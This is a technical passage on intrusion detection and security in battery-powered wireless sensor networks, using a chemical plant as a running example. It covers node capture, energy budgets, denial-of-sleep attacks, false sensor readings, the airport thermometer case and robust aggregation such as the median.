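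Gollmann and colleagues describe the simplest form of collusion, in which one node on a route drops or alters packets and the adjacent node does not report it. They knew of no reputation system, in which nodes score one another's behaviour, that could handle colluding malicious nodes. They also note that radio links often work better in one direction than in the other, so an honest monitor may miss what its neighbour does. A node that nominally has five monitors may therefore have fewer useful ones.

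When nodes run the same software, their chances of being compromised may not be independent, even if they are far apart. If an attacker can reprogram one node by radio through a flaw that all the nodes share, the chance of compromising a second is much higher than 10%. Adding monitors with the same flaw would then provide little extra protection.

### Keys that contain the damage

The simplest way to limit the damage from a captured node is to avoid using a single key for the whole network. If each pair of neighbours has a separate key, a captured node exposes only its own links. Stajano and colleagues recommend that each node share one key with the central server to protect its readings. It should share another with the gateway, the local computer that links the nodes to the server, to protect routing information. An attacker who captured one temperature node in the plant could then forge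 that node's readings but not those of the other 99.

This arrangement conflicts with aggregation in LEACH. If a cluster head merges twenty readings into one average, the base station cannot check the authentication codes on the originals. The head would have to forward all twenty readings with their codes, which would use up much of the energy that aggregation saves.

In LEAP, another key scheme, all nodes start with the same key, use it to establish separate keys with their neighbours, and then erase it. This is safe if setup finishes before an attacker can extract the shared key. Hartung and colleagues argue that it may not, because copying the key takes less than a minute, while setup could take tens of minutes if, for example, an aircraft scattered the nodes. In the plant, engineers could guard the nodes during setup, but they would also have to guard any spares that still held the original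 key.

Gollmann and colleagues question how much some of this containment achieves. Sensor radios have a short range, so an attacker close enough to use a stolen key against another node may be close enough to capture that node too. This argument is strongest where nodes are easy to reach, and weaker if the second node is behind a locked door but its signal carries through the wall, or if the attacker wants to avoid a second risky visit. Even with containment, the captured node keeps its own valid keys and so remains an insider.

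### Noticing or interrupting a capture

A node could erase its keys when somebody tampers with it. Hartung and colleagues suggest a chip that alerts the node's software when a debugger connects, giving it time to delete sensitive data. They also suggest using an accelerometer or satellite positioning to detect movement. The node could then erase its secrets, or the network could mark its later readings as suspect.

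They proposed these measures without testing them, and false triggers could be a serious problem. A sensor on a pump vibrates all day, and a maintenance worker may move it. If the node responds by erasing its keys, an engineer has to visit it before it can rejoin the network. An attacker could also shake nodes to shut them down. Marking the readings as suspect does less harm when the alarm is false, but leaves the keys available to the attacker.

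The network could instead watch for missing nodes. If rounds are 50 seconds apart, as in WSN-DS, a node offline for one minute would miss only one or two rounds, and ordinary interference could cause the same gap. A longer absence would be more suspicious, so the time needed to open the case and return the node matters as much as the copying time. Neither movement nor absence detection would have caught de Meulenaer and Standaert's attack, because the nodes stayed in place and kept transmitting.

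### Checking a node's software

Attestation lets a device prove to a verifier which software it is running. SWATT, a method for simple devices, does this without special hardware. The verifier sends a random number, which the node uses to read its memory in an unpredictable order and compute a checksum. A node with altered software could keep a copy of the original program and read from that instead, but redirecting the reads takes extra time, so the verifier rejects late answers as well as wrong ones.

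The timing check works only if the verifier knows exactly how fast an honest node should answer. Delays on a route with several radio hops could hide the extra time. A neighbour could run the check over a single hop, but that neighbour may also be compromised. The attacker could also forward the challenge to a faster computer that holds a copy of the original memory. Hartung and colleagues doubted that software checks would reliably expose a reprogrammed node, especially if it still held all the required secrets.

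Hardware-backed attestation relies less on timing. A protected part of the chip measures the software, usually by computing a hash (a short fingerprint of the program), and signs the result with a key that ordinary software cannot read. The verifier includes a fresh random number in its request, so the node can't reuse an old answer. Attackers then target the protected area instead. In a demonstration Khan describes, a researcher disturbed the supply voltage of a SAM L11 microcontroller during startup, which made its protected memory accessible to a debugger. General-purpose chips with such protected areas rarely have the defences against induced faults that are common in smart cards.

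Both methods check the program but not the sensor's surroundings. A node with genuine software will pass even if an attacker has placed a heater beside its temperature sensor, or has obtained its key through power analysis and is using that key on another device. A check at startup can miss software that an attacker changes later, while frequent checks use energy that a battery-powered node may not be able to spare.

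### Different models on different nodes

The plant could also make a copied model less useful by giving groups of nodes different models. One group might use the share of packets forwarded, another changes in a node's energy use, and a third differences between neighbouring readings. An attacker who copied one model would then know only part of what the network checks. Keeping another model at the base station would have a similar effect, since capturing a node would not reveal it.

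The benefit depends on how different the models are. Models trained on the same records often make similar mistakes, so an attack that evades one may evade others. A grayhole attacker has to drop packets whichever model is used, and one who drops very few may evade every model. The operator also has to test and update several models, some of which may detect fewer attacks than the best one. If the plant used three models, an attacker who knew where each one ran could copy all of them by capturing three nodes.

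## What detection costs in energy, and how attackers exploit the limit

Extra monitors, repeated software checks and additional detection models all draw on the same small battery. If a detector halves the battery life of the nodes in the chemical plant, an engineer has to replace their batteries twice as often. Attackers can also exploit this limit by making a node drain its battery until the detector, or the whole node, stops working.

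### The energy budget of a node

Power is energy used per second, so one milliwatt (mW) is one millijoule (mJ) per second. Two AA cells that supply 2,500 milliamp-hours at 3 volts hold about 27,000 joules (27 kJ). Dividing this by the node's average power gives its lifetime:

- At 1 mW: 27,000 J / 0.001 W = 27 million seconds, or about 312 days
- At 60 mW: 27,000 J / 0.06 W = 450,000 seconds, or about five days

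The higher figure is roughly what a radio uses while it listens. According to its data sheet, the CC2420 radio in the MICAz and TelosB nodes draws about 19 milliamps when receiving, or just under 60 mW at 3 volts. A node with this radio can average 1 mW only if the radio is off more than 98% of the time. Real cells lose charge in storage and deliver less in the cold, so these lifetimes are upper limits.

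Suppose a node in the plant draws 1 mW on average without a detector. The detector classifies one record per 50-second round, and each classification takes 10 milliseconds on a microcontroller that draws 15 mW. To collect the evidence, the node overhears 18 packets from each of five neighbours, with the radio on for 5 milliseconds per packet.

| Added task | Energy per round | Added average power | Battery life |
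|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one record | 0.15 mJ | 0.003 mW | about 312 days |
| Overhear 90 packets | 27 mJ | 0.54 mW | 203 days |
| Listen for the whole round | 3,000 mJ | 60 mW | 5 days |

Overhearing the neighbours uses 180 times as much energy as classifying the record. It would use even more if the node did not know when its neighbours transmit and had to listen between packets. Sending the result in a 5-millisecond transmission at a similar power uses 0.3 mJ, twice as much as the classification. For LoRa, a long-range radio, Alfarra and AbuSamra (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Hybrid Learning for Secure Wireless Sensor Networks*, put the energy use at about 5 mJ per packet.

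A large enough model reverses this comparison. Alfarra and AbuSamra estimate that a recurrent neural network, which processes records in sequence, uses about 300 mJ per classification on a node. Running it once a minute would add 5 mW, far more than overhearing the five neighbours.

### What each saving hides

Using fewer features saves little energy if the node still has to collect the same traffic. Dropping eight of sixteen features halves some of the arithmetic, but the large saving comes from dropping features that require listening or an extra packet. Those features are often the informative ones. For example, without a count of the packets a cluster head forwards, the detector has no direct evidence of a grayhole attack. Choosing features by their usefulness on WSN-DS also favours those that happen to reveal its four simulated attacks.

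A single decision tree needs little computation because it classifies a record by following one path. A tree ten levels deep needs at most ten comparisons, while a forest of 100 such trees needs up to 1,000. To keep a tree small, designers often require each final branch to contain a minimum share of the training records. This rule affects the rarest attacks first, because they have the fewest records to fill a branch of their own. If the minimum were 1% of WSN-DS, or 3,747 records, no final branch could contain only flooding attacks, because the dataset has just 3,312 of them.

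Quantisation shrinks a neural network by storing its weights as small integers. With 8-bit integers, the usual calculation is

q = round(w / s), where s = (largest absolute weight) / 127

If the largest weight is 1.27, then s is 0.01, and a weight of 0.034 becomes the integer 3, which stands for 0.03. These integers take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit weights, and simple microcontrollers handle integers more efficiently than decimals. Pruning, which removes the least important weights, can reduce the computation further.

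Rounding can also erase small differences in the inputs. Suppose one 8-bit scale covers all packet counts from 0 to 1,350, the most that a head received in the sample rows of WSN-DS. Each step is then about 5.3 packets, so 17 and 18 round to the same value, and the detector can't distinguish a grayhole head that drops one packet in eighteen from a head that forwards all of them. A separate scale for each count would avoid this problem.

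Monitors can also listen in only some rounds, a form of duty cycling. If a monitor listens in a random 10% of rounds, overhearing adds only 0.054 mW and the node lasts about 296 days instead of 203. The chance of missing an attack that lasts k rounds is 0.9ᵏ, which is 90% for one round and 12% for twenty. The rounds have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who learns a monitor's schedule, perhaps by capturing the node, can behave well whenever that monitor listens.

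If five monitors take turns, each does a fifth of the work. But the network receives one report per round instead of five, so a single compromised monitor determines the result during its turn. Each new monitor also lacks the previous monitor's observations unless that monitor sends them by radio.

Moving the model to a cluster head or the base station removes the computation from ordinary nodes, but those nodes may have to send more data, and the model can use only the data that reaches it.

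### Measurements on a Raspberry Pi and on a microcontroller

*Evaluating Machine Learning-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems in IoT*, by Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), compares seven detectors on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 8 GB of memory and a four-core processor, which served as a gateway between devices and the wider network. Alfarra and AbuSamra put a sensor node's working memory at no more than 256 KB, about 1/30,000 of the Pi's. A Raspberry Pi 4 also draws around 3 watts when nearly idle, so it would drain the plant's two AA cells in about two and a half hours.

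Jamshidi and colleagues tested seven detectors: a decision tree, a random forest, k-nearest neighbours (KNN, which compares each new record with stored examples) and four neural networks. They trained the detectors on CICIDS2017, which records attacks on ordinary computer networks. They then attacked the gateway with floods of traffic, password guessing and port scans, and repeated the tests 15 times. They estimated energy use with PowerTop, a program that infers power from a computer's activity, rather than measuring it with a meter on the power supply.

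KNN used the most energy in every attack, which is plausible because it does most of its computation when it classifies. The results for decision trees are contradictory. When describing their energy chart, the researchers rank the tree and the LSTM, a recurrent neural network, as the two most efficient detectors. In the summary that follows, they say that the tree, KNN and the random forest use significantly more energy than the neural networks. Their analysis of variance shows that the seven detectors differ in energy use, but not which description is correct.

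The decision tree placed a high load on the processor, which Jamshidi and colleagues attribute to its recursive splitting. But a tree splits the data during training and afterwards only follows a path, so the high load may reflect the software and how it grouped records rather than the arithmetic the model needs. Their statistical tables for processor load and processor usage are also almost identical despite having different units, which suggests a copying error. They also contradict themselves, writing that central control of the network both raised and lowered energy use.

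*Intelligent defense at the edge* (Kumar and Jerlin, 2026), a survey of 114 studies, ranks the models in nearly the opposite order to those processor measurements. It rates the computational demand of a pruned decision tree as very low and that of an LSTM as high, and describes LSTMs as difficult to use on low-power devices. This ranking is more convincing for a microcontroller, because a small tree needs few operations and a simple processor cannot run many of an LSTM's calculations in parallel. However, the ratings are verbal categories, not measurements in joules. The survey also notes that many studies leave out energy use and that very few test detectors on real devices.

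The survey also lists the Raspberry Pi as resource-constrained hardware, alongside the ESP32 and STM32 microcontroller families. In a battery-powered sensor network, results from the Pi apply at best to a gateway or base station.

Timing a model on a PC is even weaker evidence of how much energy it would use on a node. Suppose a laptop classifies 100,000 records per second, or one every 0.01 ms. Multiplying that time by the 250 mW that an active microcontroller might draw gives 0.0025 mJ per record, but this combines the laptop's speed with the microcontroller's power. If the microcontroller takes 100 times as long, the true figure is 0.25 mJ. The laptop may also process thousands of records together, while a node receives them one at a time and has to wake up for each.

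A "resource-aware" detector does not necessarily use less energy. The detector in *Resource-Aware CNN-IIDS for Intrusion Detection in WSNs with Multi-Dataset Evaluation* (Dhengre, 2026) combines traffic features with measurements of each node's resources. These measurements may help identify an attack that drains batteries, but including them does not reduce the node's own energy use, and a captured node can falsify them.

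Alfarra and AbuSamra came closer to measuring a node's energy use. They connected power meters to a LoPy4, a development board with an ESP32 microcontroller, and to a Raspberry Pi Zero W that served as the gateway. Their simulated energy use was within 5% of the LoPy4 measurements.

### Checking in two stages

A two-stage detector applies a cheap test to every record and an expensive one only to records that look suspicious. If the first stage costs e₁, the second e₂, and a share p of the records goes on to the second, the average cost per record is

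E = e₁ + p × e₂

The saving depends on keeping p small. An attack that the first stage labels normal never reaches the second, so the second stage cannot make up for a poor first stage, however accurate it is. If the first stage forwards 90% of attacks and the second recognises 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%.

Alfarra and AbuSamra put a rule filter on each node and a neural network on the gateway. The filter checks the node's outgoing packets and uses at most 0.05 mJ per packet. It flags a packet if the gaps between recent packets vary more than three times as much as usual, or if too many of the last 50 packets went to the same address. The neural network, pruned by half and stored as 8-bit integers, uses 28 mJ to process a batch of 32 windows, each covering five packets. A random 1% of the packets that the filter classifies as benign also goes to the gateway as an audit.

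The address rule depends heavily on the type of network. It flags traffic when the entropy of the destinations, a measure of how widely they vary, falls below 0.2. A node that always reports to the same gateway has an entropy of zero, so the rule would flag it constantly. In LEACH, a member's cluster head changes from round to round, which raises the entropy. Before copying this threshold to another network, an operator would need to check how much normal traffic it flags there.

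The 1% audit could eventually expose an attack that the filter misses. The chance that at least one of n packets enters the audit is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 50% after 69 packets and 95% after 299. At the simulated rate of five packets a minute, 299 packets take about an hour. The neural network may still misclassify a packet that enters the audit. The filter also runs on the node that sends the packets, so an attacker who captures the node can switch off both the filter and the audit.

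Alfarra and AbuSamra report an accuracy of 98%, with recalls of 95% for blackhole, 90% for grayhole and 84% for flooding attacks. Only two windows of scheduling attacks remained after they prepared the data, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well the system detects that attack. They give recall for the whole system but not for the filter alone. They also say the confusion matrix behind these results covers all 308,598 windows, including the 85% they used for training.

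They report that half the nodes were still working after 69 days, compared with 38 days when every node ran a recurrent network and 51 days with a signature-based detector at the gateway. Removing only the filter cut the lifetime to 39 days. However, each simulation covered only 30 minutes, so all these lifetimes are extrapolations, and 69 days is more than 3,000 times the simulated period.

The paper's figures do not fully explain the gain. The simulated lithium-ion battery holds about 33 kJ at a typical 3.7 volts, so it supplies an average of 5.6 mW over a 69-day life. Sending five packets a minute at 5 mJ each uses only 0.4 mW. Even if the filter stopped nearly all of those transmissions, it should extend the battery's life by about five days rather than thirty. Bursts of extra traffic and packets relayed for other nodes may account for some of the difference.

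The reported lifetime also falls to 51 days without quantisation, which is harder to explain because the quantised model runs on the gateway and the lifetime counts only sensor nodes. It is unclear how the filter treats ordinary readings, which have to reach the base station even when nothing is wrong. The filter can save the energy used to send packets for inspection, but the nodes still need energy to deliver the plant's temperatures.

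The first model's confidence can also determine which records go to the second stage. A small classifier on the cluster head estimates the probability that a record is normal. The head accepts the record if the estimate is above a threshold, such as 90%, and sends less certain cases to a second model. This might be an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal traffic. An unfamiliar attack should produce a large reconstruction error even if nobody has labelled an example of it.

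This design saves energy only while most traffic is easy to classify. It also depends on the first model being uncertain when it is wrong. A supervised classifier can label a new kind of attack "normal" with high confidence, and the attack then never reaches the autoencoder, which might have recognised it. Sending traffic to the autoencoder at a lower level of uncertainty would catch more of these attacks, but it would also increase p and energy use.

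### Keeping the radio awake

A denial-of-sleep attack drains a node's battery by using traffic or interference to keep its radio on. In the plant, a node that averages 1 mW in normal use would last about 312 days, but only five days if an attacker kept its radio on constantly. The attacker can use a laptop plugged into the mains, so their own energy use hardly matters.

Many nodes save energy by switching on the radio briefly at intervals to check for a signal. Suppose a node checks once a second for 10 milliseconds, which accounts for 0.6 mW of its average power draw of 1 mW. If it detects a signal, it stays awake for 100 milliseconds to receive the packet. An attacker who transmits noise or a meaningless packet at every check raises the radio's average draw to 6 mW and the node's total to 6.4 mW, so the battery lasts 49 days. The attacker needs no key, because the node has already used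 the energy by the time it finds that the packet is invalid.

Interference can similarly cause extra transmissions. A node that receives no acknowledgement usually sends the packet again, so an attacker who blocks acknowledgements makes it repeat packets that have already arrived. The flooding attack on LEACH exploits the start of each round, when ordinary nodes have to keep their receivers on.

Based on simulations and measurements on the LoPy4, Alfarra and AbuSamra report that nodes with no limit on retransmissions lost more than 30% of their operating life during repeated gateway outages, while nodes that stopped after three attempts lost less than 5%. Jamming the gateway would force the same retries, although the outages in the study were not attacks. A jammer who also kept the nodes' receivers on could shorten their operating life by more than these figures indicate.

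Gradual drain is easy to mistake for an ageing battery. An unexpected rise in energy use at several neighbouring nodes would be better evidence of an attack, as long as the base station accounts for which of them recently served as cluster heads.

### Making the detector work harder

Attackers can also target the energy that the detector itself uses. In a two-stage system, they can send traffic that looks suspicious enough to reach the expensive model. Suppose the first stage costs 0.1 mJ and the second 10 mJ:

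- With 2% of records escalated: 0.1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.3 mJ per record
- With 100% escalated: 0.1 + 1 × 10 = 10.1 mJ per record

The detector now uses about 34 times as much energy. If a cluster head examines one record a second and uses 1 mW for everything else, its battery life falls from 240 days to 28. The attacker does not need to fool either model, because running the second one can drain the battery even if it classifies every record correctly.

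In Alfarra and AbuSamra's system, the computationally demanding model runs on the gateway, but the sensor node uses energy to transmit each flagged packet. Filtering takes 0.05 mJ per packet and forwarding takes another 5 mJ, so the average is 0.3 mJ per packet when 5% are flagged. If all were flagged, it would be 5.05 mJ, about 17 times as much. An outsider might cause this by jamming the channel intermittently, because the delays would make an honest node's packets irregular enough to trigger the timing rule. The flagged share stayed between 4% and 6% in their simulated mixed attacks, but those attackers were not trying to raise it.

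A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. One version targets processors that skip multiplications by zero. If a layer has 1,000 multiplications and normal traffic lets the processor skip 600, an input that leaves no zeros makes it perform 2.5 times as many. Language models are more vulnerable because an attacker may be able to make them process or produce longer text.

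Most small detectors give attackers less opportunity to increase energy use. A neural network without zero-skipping performs the same number of operations for every input of the same size. In a decision tree, an attacker might force a path of 15 comparisons instead of three, but even the longer path uses far less energy than receiving a packet. Sponge examples are therefore a greater concern for larger models at a gateway than for a small tree on a node.

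An early-exit network has a classifier partway through and stops there if that classifier's confidence is high enough. Suppose an early exit uses 1 mJ, the full network uses 10 mJ, and 90% of normal traffic exits early. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 mJ per input. A slowdown attack alters inputs to keep the first classifier's confidence too low for an early exit, which raises energy use to 10 mJ per input, about five times the normal average.

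An attacker who has copied the model from a captured node can search for such inputs in private. But researchers have mainly demonstrated sponge and slowdown attacks on text and images, where the attacker can choose the input almost freely. In a sensor network, the attacker has to send real packets that produce a suitable record, and other nodes' traffic may change the counts. Attacks that work on images may therefore not work against a detector in the plant.

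### Limits on energy use

The simplest defence against repeated requests or retries is a rate limit. Alfarra and AbuSamra's nodes try to send a flagged window three times, then store it until the gateway is available again. In their power measurements, the limit reduced wasted radio energy by more than 70%. At 5 mJ per transmission, three attempts use at most 15 mJ per packet. But the buffer is small, so during a long outage a node would have to delete some suspicious records or stop collecting new ones. An attacker could therefore jam the gateway to make nodes lose evidence of another attack.

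A rate limit on replies does not reduce the energy a node uses to receive requests. It may also delay readings that the operator needs in an emergency. For example, a leak in the plant could make many sensors report at once and exceed a limit designed for quiet periods.

An energy cap limits how much energy the detector can use over a given period. If the first check uses 0.1 mJ and the second uses 10 mJ, as before, a cluster head that escalates at most 5% of its records uses no more than 0.6 mJ per record on average. At one record a second, it lasts at least 195 days even if an attacker makes every record look suspicious, but the other 95% of records get no second check.

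The choice of which records to examine then matters. Suppose 99 decoys and one real attack arrive in an interval, and the cap allows five checks. If the head checks records in order of arrival, an attacker can use up all five checks with decoys and then send the real attack. Choosing five records at random gives a 5% chance of examining the attack. If the attacker repeats this pattern over 20 intervals, the chance of examining a real attack at least once rises to 64%. A separate allowance for each neighbour would prevent one node from using up everyone's checks, although a Sybil attacker with several identities could claim several allowances.

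The detector also needs a rule for the remaining suspicious records. If it treats them as normal, the attacker can act with little inspection for a period. Treating them as attacks could cut off honest nodes, and storing them takes memory and delays the energy use. In every case, the head should report that it has reached its cap, because one short message uses little energy and may be the only sign that someone is exhausting the detector.

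Caps based on battery level need particular care because an attacker could drain a node first and attack once it skips inspection. Alfarra and AbuSamra list a rule that skips deep inspection when a node has less than 15% of its charge left, though elsewhere they describe low battery as a reason to flag traffic. Keeping the radio on at 60 mW would drain two AA cells to that threshold in about 4.4 days. The node would still report temperatures, so the operator might not realise that deep inspection had stopped.

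Authenticated wake-up reduces the energy a node uses to listen. The node keeps its main radio off until a second, very low-power receiver picks up a secret code. If that receiver draws 0.01 mW, it adds 1% to a 1 mW power budget. The code has to change each time, or an attacker could record and replay it. Each new code can be generated from a shared key and a counter, for example. A 16-bit code has 65,536 possible values, so an attacker making 100 random guesses a second would wake the node about once every 11 minutes, which would have almost no effect on its battery.

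This protection works mainly against outsiders. An insider that holds the key can produce a valid code and wake its neighbours as often as the rules allow. If a cluster shares one wake-up key so that its head can address everyone at once, capturing any member exposes them all. Low-power receivers also tend to have a shorter range. A jammer can still block a genuine wake-up signal, which wouldn't drain the node's battery but would make it miss the message.

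For nodes without a second receiver, a short authentication code at the start of each packet is a cheaper partial defence. If the node can reject a false packet after 1 millisecond instead of 5, receiving it uses 0.06 mJ instead of 0.3 mJ. An attacker would then have to send five times as many packets to drain the same amount of energy.

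## How false sensor readings mislead the detector and the operator

An authentication code lets a node reject a forged packet early, but it doesn't show whether the temperature in a genuine packet is correct. In the chemical plant, an attacker could make a failing pump look healthy, or a healthy one look hot enough to shut down, while every packet passes its checks. Illiano and Lupu explain in *Detecting Malicious Data Injections in Event Detection Wireless Sensor Networks* that false readings can mask a real event or create a fake one that triggers an unwanted response.

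### Four ways to falsify a reading

In false data injection, a compromised node sends a made-up reading signed with its own valid key. For example, a node on a pump bearing measures 95 °C but reports 71 °C, and the base station accepts the packet because the signature is valid. *A Survey on Wireless Sensor Network Security* (2010) cites this problem as a reason to use intrusion detection.

In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine packet and sends it again later. The authentication code is still correct because the message has not changed. A counter or timestamp inside the message stops outsiders by letting the receiver reject old packets. But an insider can copy yesterday's temperature into a new packet, add the current time and sign it. A full day of copied readings looks more natural than invented numbers because it contains the pump's usual noise and daily rhythm.

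A compromised cluster head can falsify an aggregate even when every member node sends the reading it measured, for example by sending 65 °C to the base station when the average of those readings is 74 °C.

In physical spoofing, an attacker changes the surroundings of an uncompromised sensor, for example by using a heater near a temperature sensor. The attacker needs neither a key nor access to the node's software. Wagner (2004) points out in *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* that this works even on nodes in tamper-resistant packaging.

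A detector that looks only at traffic can miss false sensor readings. A packet reporting 71 °C has the same size, timing and route as one reporting 95 °C, and a cluster head that sends a false average still sends the expected number of packets. An outsider who replays packets may raise the packet count, but an insider can replace each current reading with an old one without changing the count. *A Provenance-Driven Trust Framework with Physics-Consistent Validation for Secure Wireless Sensor Networks* (Abouelkheir, 2026) notes that the WSN-DS dataset contains no physical readings, so a high score on it is no evidence that a detector would notice a false temperature.

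### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

In April 2026, somebody appears to have spoofed a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. On the evening of 15 April, its temperature reading was already falling when it jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar jump occurred on 6 April. Users of the betting site Polymarket won about $14,000 on that day's highest temperature and about $20,000 on the highest temperature on 15 April. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that the national weather service complained to the airport police about tampering, but that nobody had confirmed the exact cause. One meteorologist thought the most likely explanation was a heating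 device near the sensor.

The same trick would work on a battery-powered node in a sensor network, although the station is not one. A range check would not have helped, because 22 °C is a plausible temperature for Paris in April. Comparing temperature with humidity might not have helped either, because humidity fell sharply at the same time, as it should when air warms. Heating air by 5 °C lowers its relative humidity by roughly a quarter if the amount of water in it stays the same. This comparison would be more useful against an attacker who forges the temperature in software but not the humidity.

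The neighbouring stations provided better evidence. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that none of them recorded a matching change. People also noticed the jumps quickly because they were watching this station more closely than most temperature sensors in a chemical plant are watched. They included members of a French weather association and a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance based on the station's readings.

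### A drift that stays below the threshold

The Paris jumps were abrupt, so a check on how fast the temperature changed could have flagged them. An attacker with more time can avoid such a check. Suppose the pump bearing stays at 71 °C while a compromised node adds 0.05 °C per sample, reporting 71.05 °C, then 71.10 °C, and so on. The base station compares each reading with the mean of the previous ten and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.5 °C. From the tenth false sample onwards, the difference is

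0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 0.05 × 5.5 = 0.275 °C

The difference between each false reading and the mean stays at 0.275 °C because the false readings also raise the mean. After 100 samples the node reports 76 °C, which is 5 °C too high, and the alarm has never gone off. With one sample per 50-second round, this takes about 83 minutes.

For a drift of d per sample and a window of w earlier readings, the difference settles at d(w + 1)/2. An attacker who knows the threshold τ can therefore add up to 2τ/(w + 1) per sample:

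| Earlier readings in the mean | Largest drift without an alarm | Time to reach a 5 °C error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 °C per sample | 46 minutes |
| 100 | 0.0099 °C per sample | 7 hours |

The longer window slows the attacker but also makes false alarms more likely. A healthy pump that steadily warmed by 1 °C over 100 samples would set off the 100-reading check. Any window that moves with the node's own reports still lets the attacker control the reference value.

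### What the neighbours add

Comparing the node with its neighbours takes that control away, as long as the neighbours report true readings. If their temperatures are steady and the base station allows the same 0.5 °C difference, the alarm goes off at the eleventh false sample, when the error reaches 0.55 °C.

Pumps rarely run at the same temperature, so the base station would have to learn each node's usual difference from its neighbours. If the bearing is normally 4 °C warmer than the median of the nearby sensors, a change in that difference is suspicious. But if the base station keeps updating the usual difference from live readings, a slow drift can shift that difference just as it shifted the moving average. A fixed difference avoids this problem but goes out of date when a pump ages or its load changes.

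*A Secure Aggregation Protocol for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2010) describes a two-step check. A node flags a neighbour as suspect when the neighbour's estimate differs from its own by more than three standard deviations. It then requests estimates from all its neighbours. If the suspect's estimate also differs significantly from the majority, the protocol treats the suspect as malicious. Otherwise the network keeps using its data. With a standard deviation of 1 °C, a neighbour would first flag the drifting node at sample 61, when the node's error reached 3.05 °C.

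The first step would also raise many false suspicions. If two honest readings vary independently with the same standard deviation, their difference has a standard deviation 1.41 times as large. About 3.4% of comparisons between honest nodes would then exceed the limit. The second step should clear most of these nodes, but each poll requires several radio transmissions. The protocol also assumes that readings in a neighbourhood follow a single normal distribution, which is more realistic for the air in an open hall than for bearings on separate pumps.

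Cryptography can also make a report depend on several nodes. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Protocols for Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) describes an interleaved hop-by-hop authentication scheme that does this. The scheme guarantees that the base station will detect false injected packets, but only while attackers have compromised no more than a set number of nodes.

### Why a median is safer than an average

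Operators often need a single figure for a whole area, such as its average temperature. Wagner gives the example of a building that turns on its air conditioning when that average passes a threshold. Someone who wants a cooler office can hold a lighter under one sensor, which raises its reading by hundreds of degrees and pushes the average past the threshold.

If one of n nodes changes its reading by Δ, the average changes by Δ/n. To raise the average temperature reported by 20 nodes in a pump hall by 3 °C, an attacker can add 60 °C to one node's reading. Encryption and better routing don't prevent this, because the weakness is in the average itself. The sum is vulnerable in the same way, and one node can also lower the minimum or raise the maximum by any amount.

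The median, the middle value after sorting, is much harder to move. Suppose the 20 honest readings run from 60 °C to 79 °C in steps of one degree. The attacker replaces the lowest ones with 120 °C, the highest value the base station accepts:

| False readings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 69.5 °C | 69.5 °C |
| 1 of 20 | 72.5 °C | 70.5 °C |
| 9 of 20 | 94.7 °C | 78.5 °C |
| 10 of 20 | 97.3 °C | 99.5 °C |

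Without the base station's upper limit on readings, one false reading of 1,000 °C would raise the average to 116.5 °C but leave the median at 70.5 °C. With nine false readings, the median is 9 °C too high but still lies between two genuine readings. With ten, one of the two middle values is false, so the attacker can raise the median as high as that limit allows.

Wagner expresses this as a breakdown point, the share of false inputs at which the error can grow without limit. It is zero for the average and one half for the median. A trimmed average that discards the highest and lowest 5% of readings has a breakdown point of 5%. He also calls an aggregation function (k, α)-resilient if the worst attack by k nodes increases its typical error by no more than a factor of α. For the median, when k is much smaller than the number of nodes,

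α ≈ √(1 + 0.101k²)

Suppose 100 sensors measure the same temperature with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Without an attack, the median is less accurate than the average, with a typical error of 0.25 °C instead of 0.2 °C. If an attacker controls three of the sensors, the median's error rises to only about 0.35 °C, but the attacker can make the average's error arbitrarily large.

### How a local attacker gets the necessary half

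Wagner recommends the median on the assumption that attackers can compromise a few nodes but not half the network. The attacker who captured ten nodes in one pump hall controls only 10% of the plant's 100 nodes, so the plant-wide median would still be fairly accurate, but it would show almost nothing about one pump. The hall's own median would take exactly half its inputs from those ten nodes, so Wagner's assumption would not hold there.

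The attacker needs even fewer nodes if the base station compares a bearing with only its nearest neighbours. Three false readings out of five are enough to control the median, as are two out of three. The attacker can also use a heater to warm several adjacent sensors without compromising any of them. A smaller comparison group gives a better estimate of the correct local temperature, but the attacker can falsify most of its readings more easily.

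Wagner assumes that every reading reaches a trusted base station separately, and he leaves open the problem of combining data inside the network, as cluster heads do. Suppose five cluster heads each average the readings from 20 sensors, and the base station takes the median of the five averages. An attacker needs to capture only one sensor in each of three clusters, or 3% of the plant's sensors, to move the result by any amount. The heads could compute medians instead, but a compromised head can still report any number.

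Spot checks could limit that last attack with a moderate increase in traffic. The head sends its aggregate first, and in a random 5% of rounds the base station then requests the 20 original readings with their authentication codes. This raises the head's average from one packet per round to two, compared with 20 if it always forwarded the originals. A head that sent false aggregates for 20 rounds would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of escaping every check, falling to about 5% after 60 rounds. The choice of rounds must stay secret from the head until it has sent the aggregate. However, the check does not expose a member that signed a false reading.

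### PhyProvTrust-WSN step by step

Abouelkheir's framework, PhyProvTrust-WSN, combines several of these ideas. It responds to a scenario much like the drift example, in which a compromised node slowly raises the temperature it reports, a cluster head merges the false value with genuine ones, and the base station acts on the result.

The first stage calculates an expected value for each reading. It combines the node's recent average, the readings of its neighbours and the limits of what is physically possible. With three or more neighbours it uses their median, and otherwise their mean. A deviation score between 0 and 1 then measures how far the reading x is from the expected value x̂:

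D = min(1, |x − x̂| / τ)

Here τ is the largest deviation the operator considers normal, based on the errors of the same prediction on harmless data. Suppose the framework gives equal weight to the moving average and the neighbours, and τ is 0.5 °C. For the drifting node, D reaches its maximum of 1 at sample 15. With the moving average alone, D would have stayed at 0.55.

Next, the framework adds the reading to a provenance graph, a record of where data came from and what happened to it. One entry might represent the bearing measurement, a second the average that included it, and a third the decision to slow the pump. Each link runs from cause to effect and has a weight for how much the cause influenced the effect. If the bearing node later turns out to be compromised, an engineer can trace which averages and decisions it affected. The nodes keep only recent links, so the record of an attack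 that lasts longer than this history may be incomplete.

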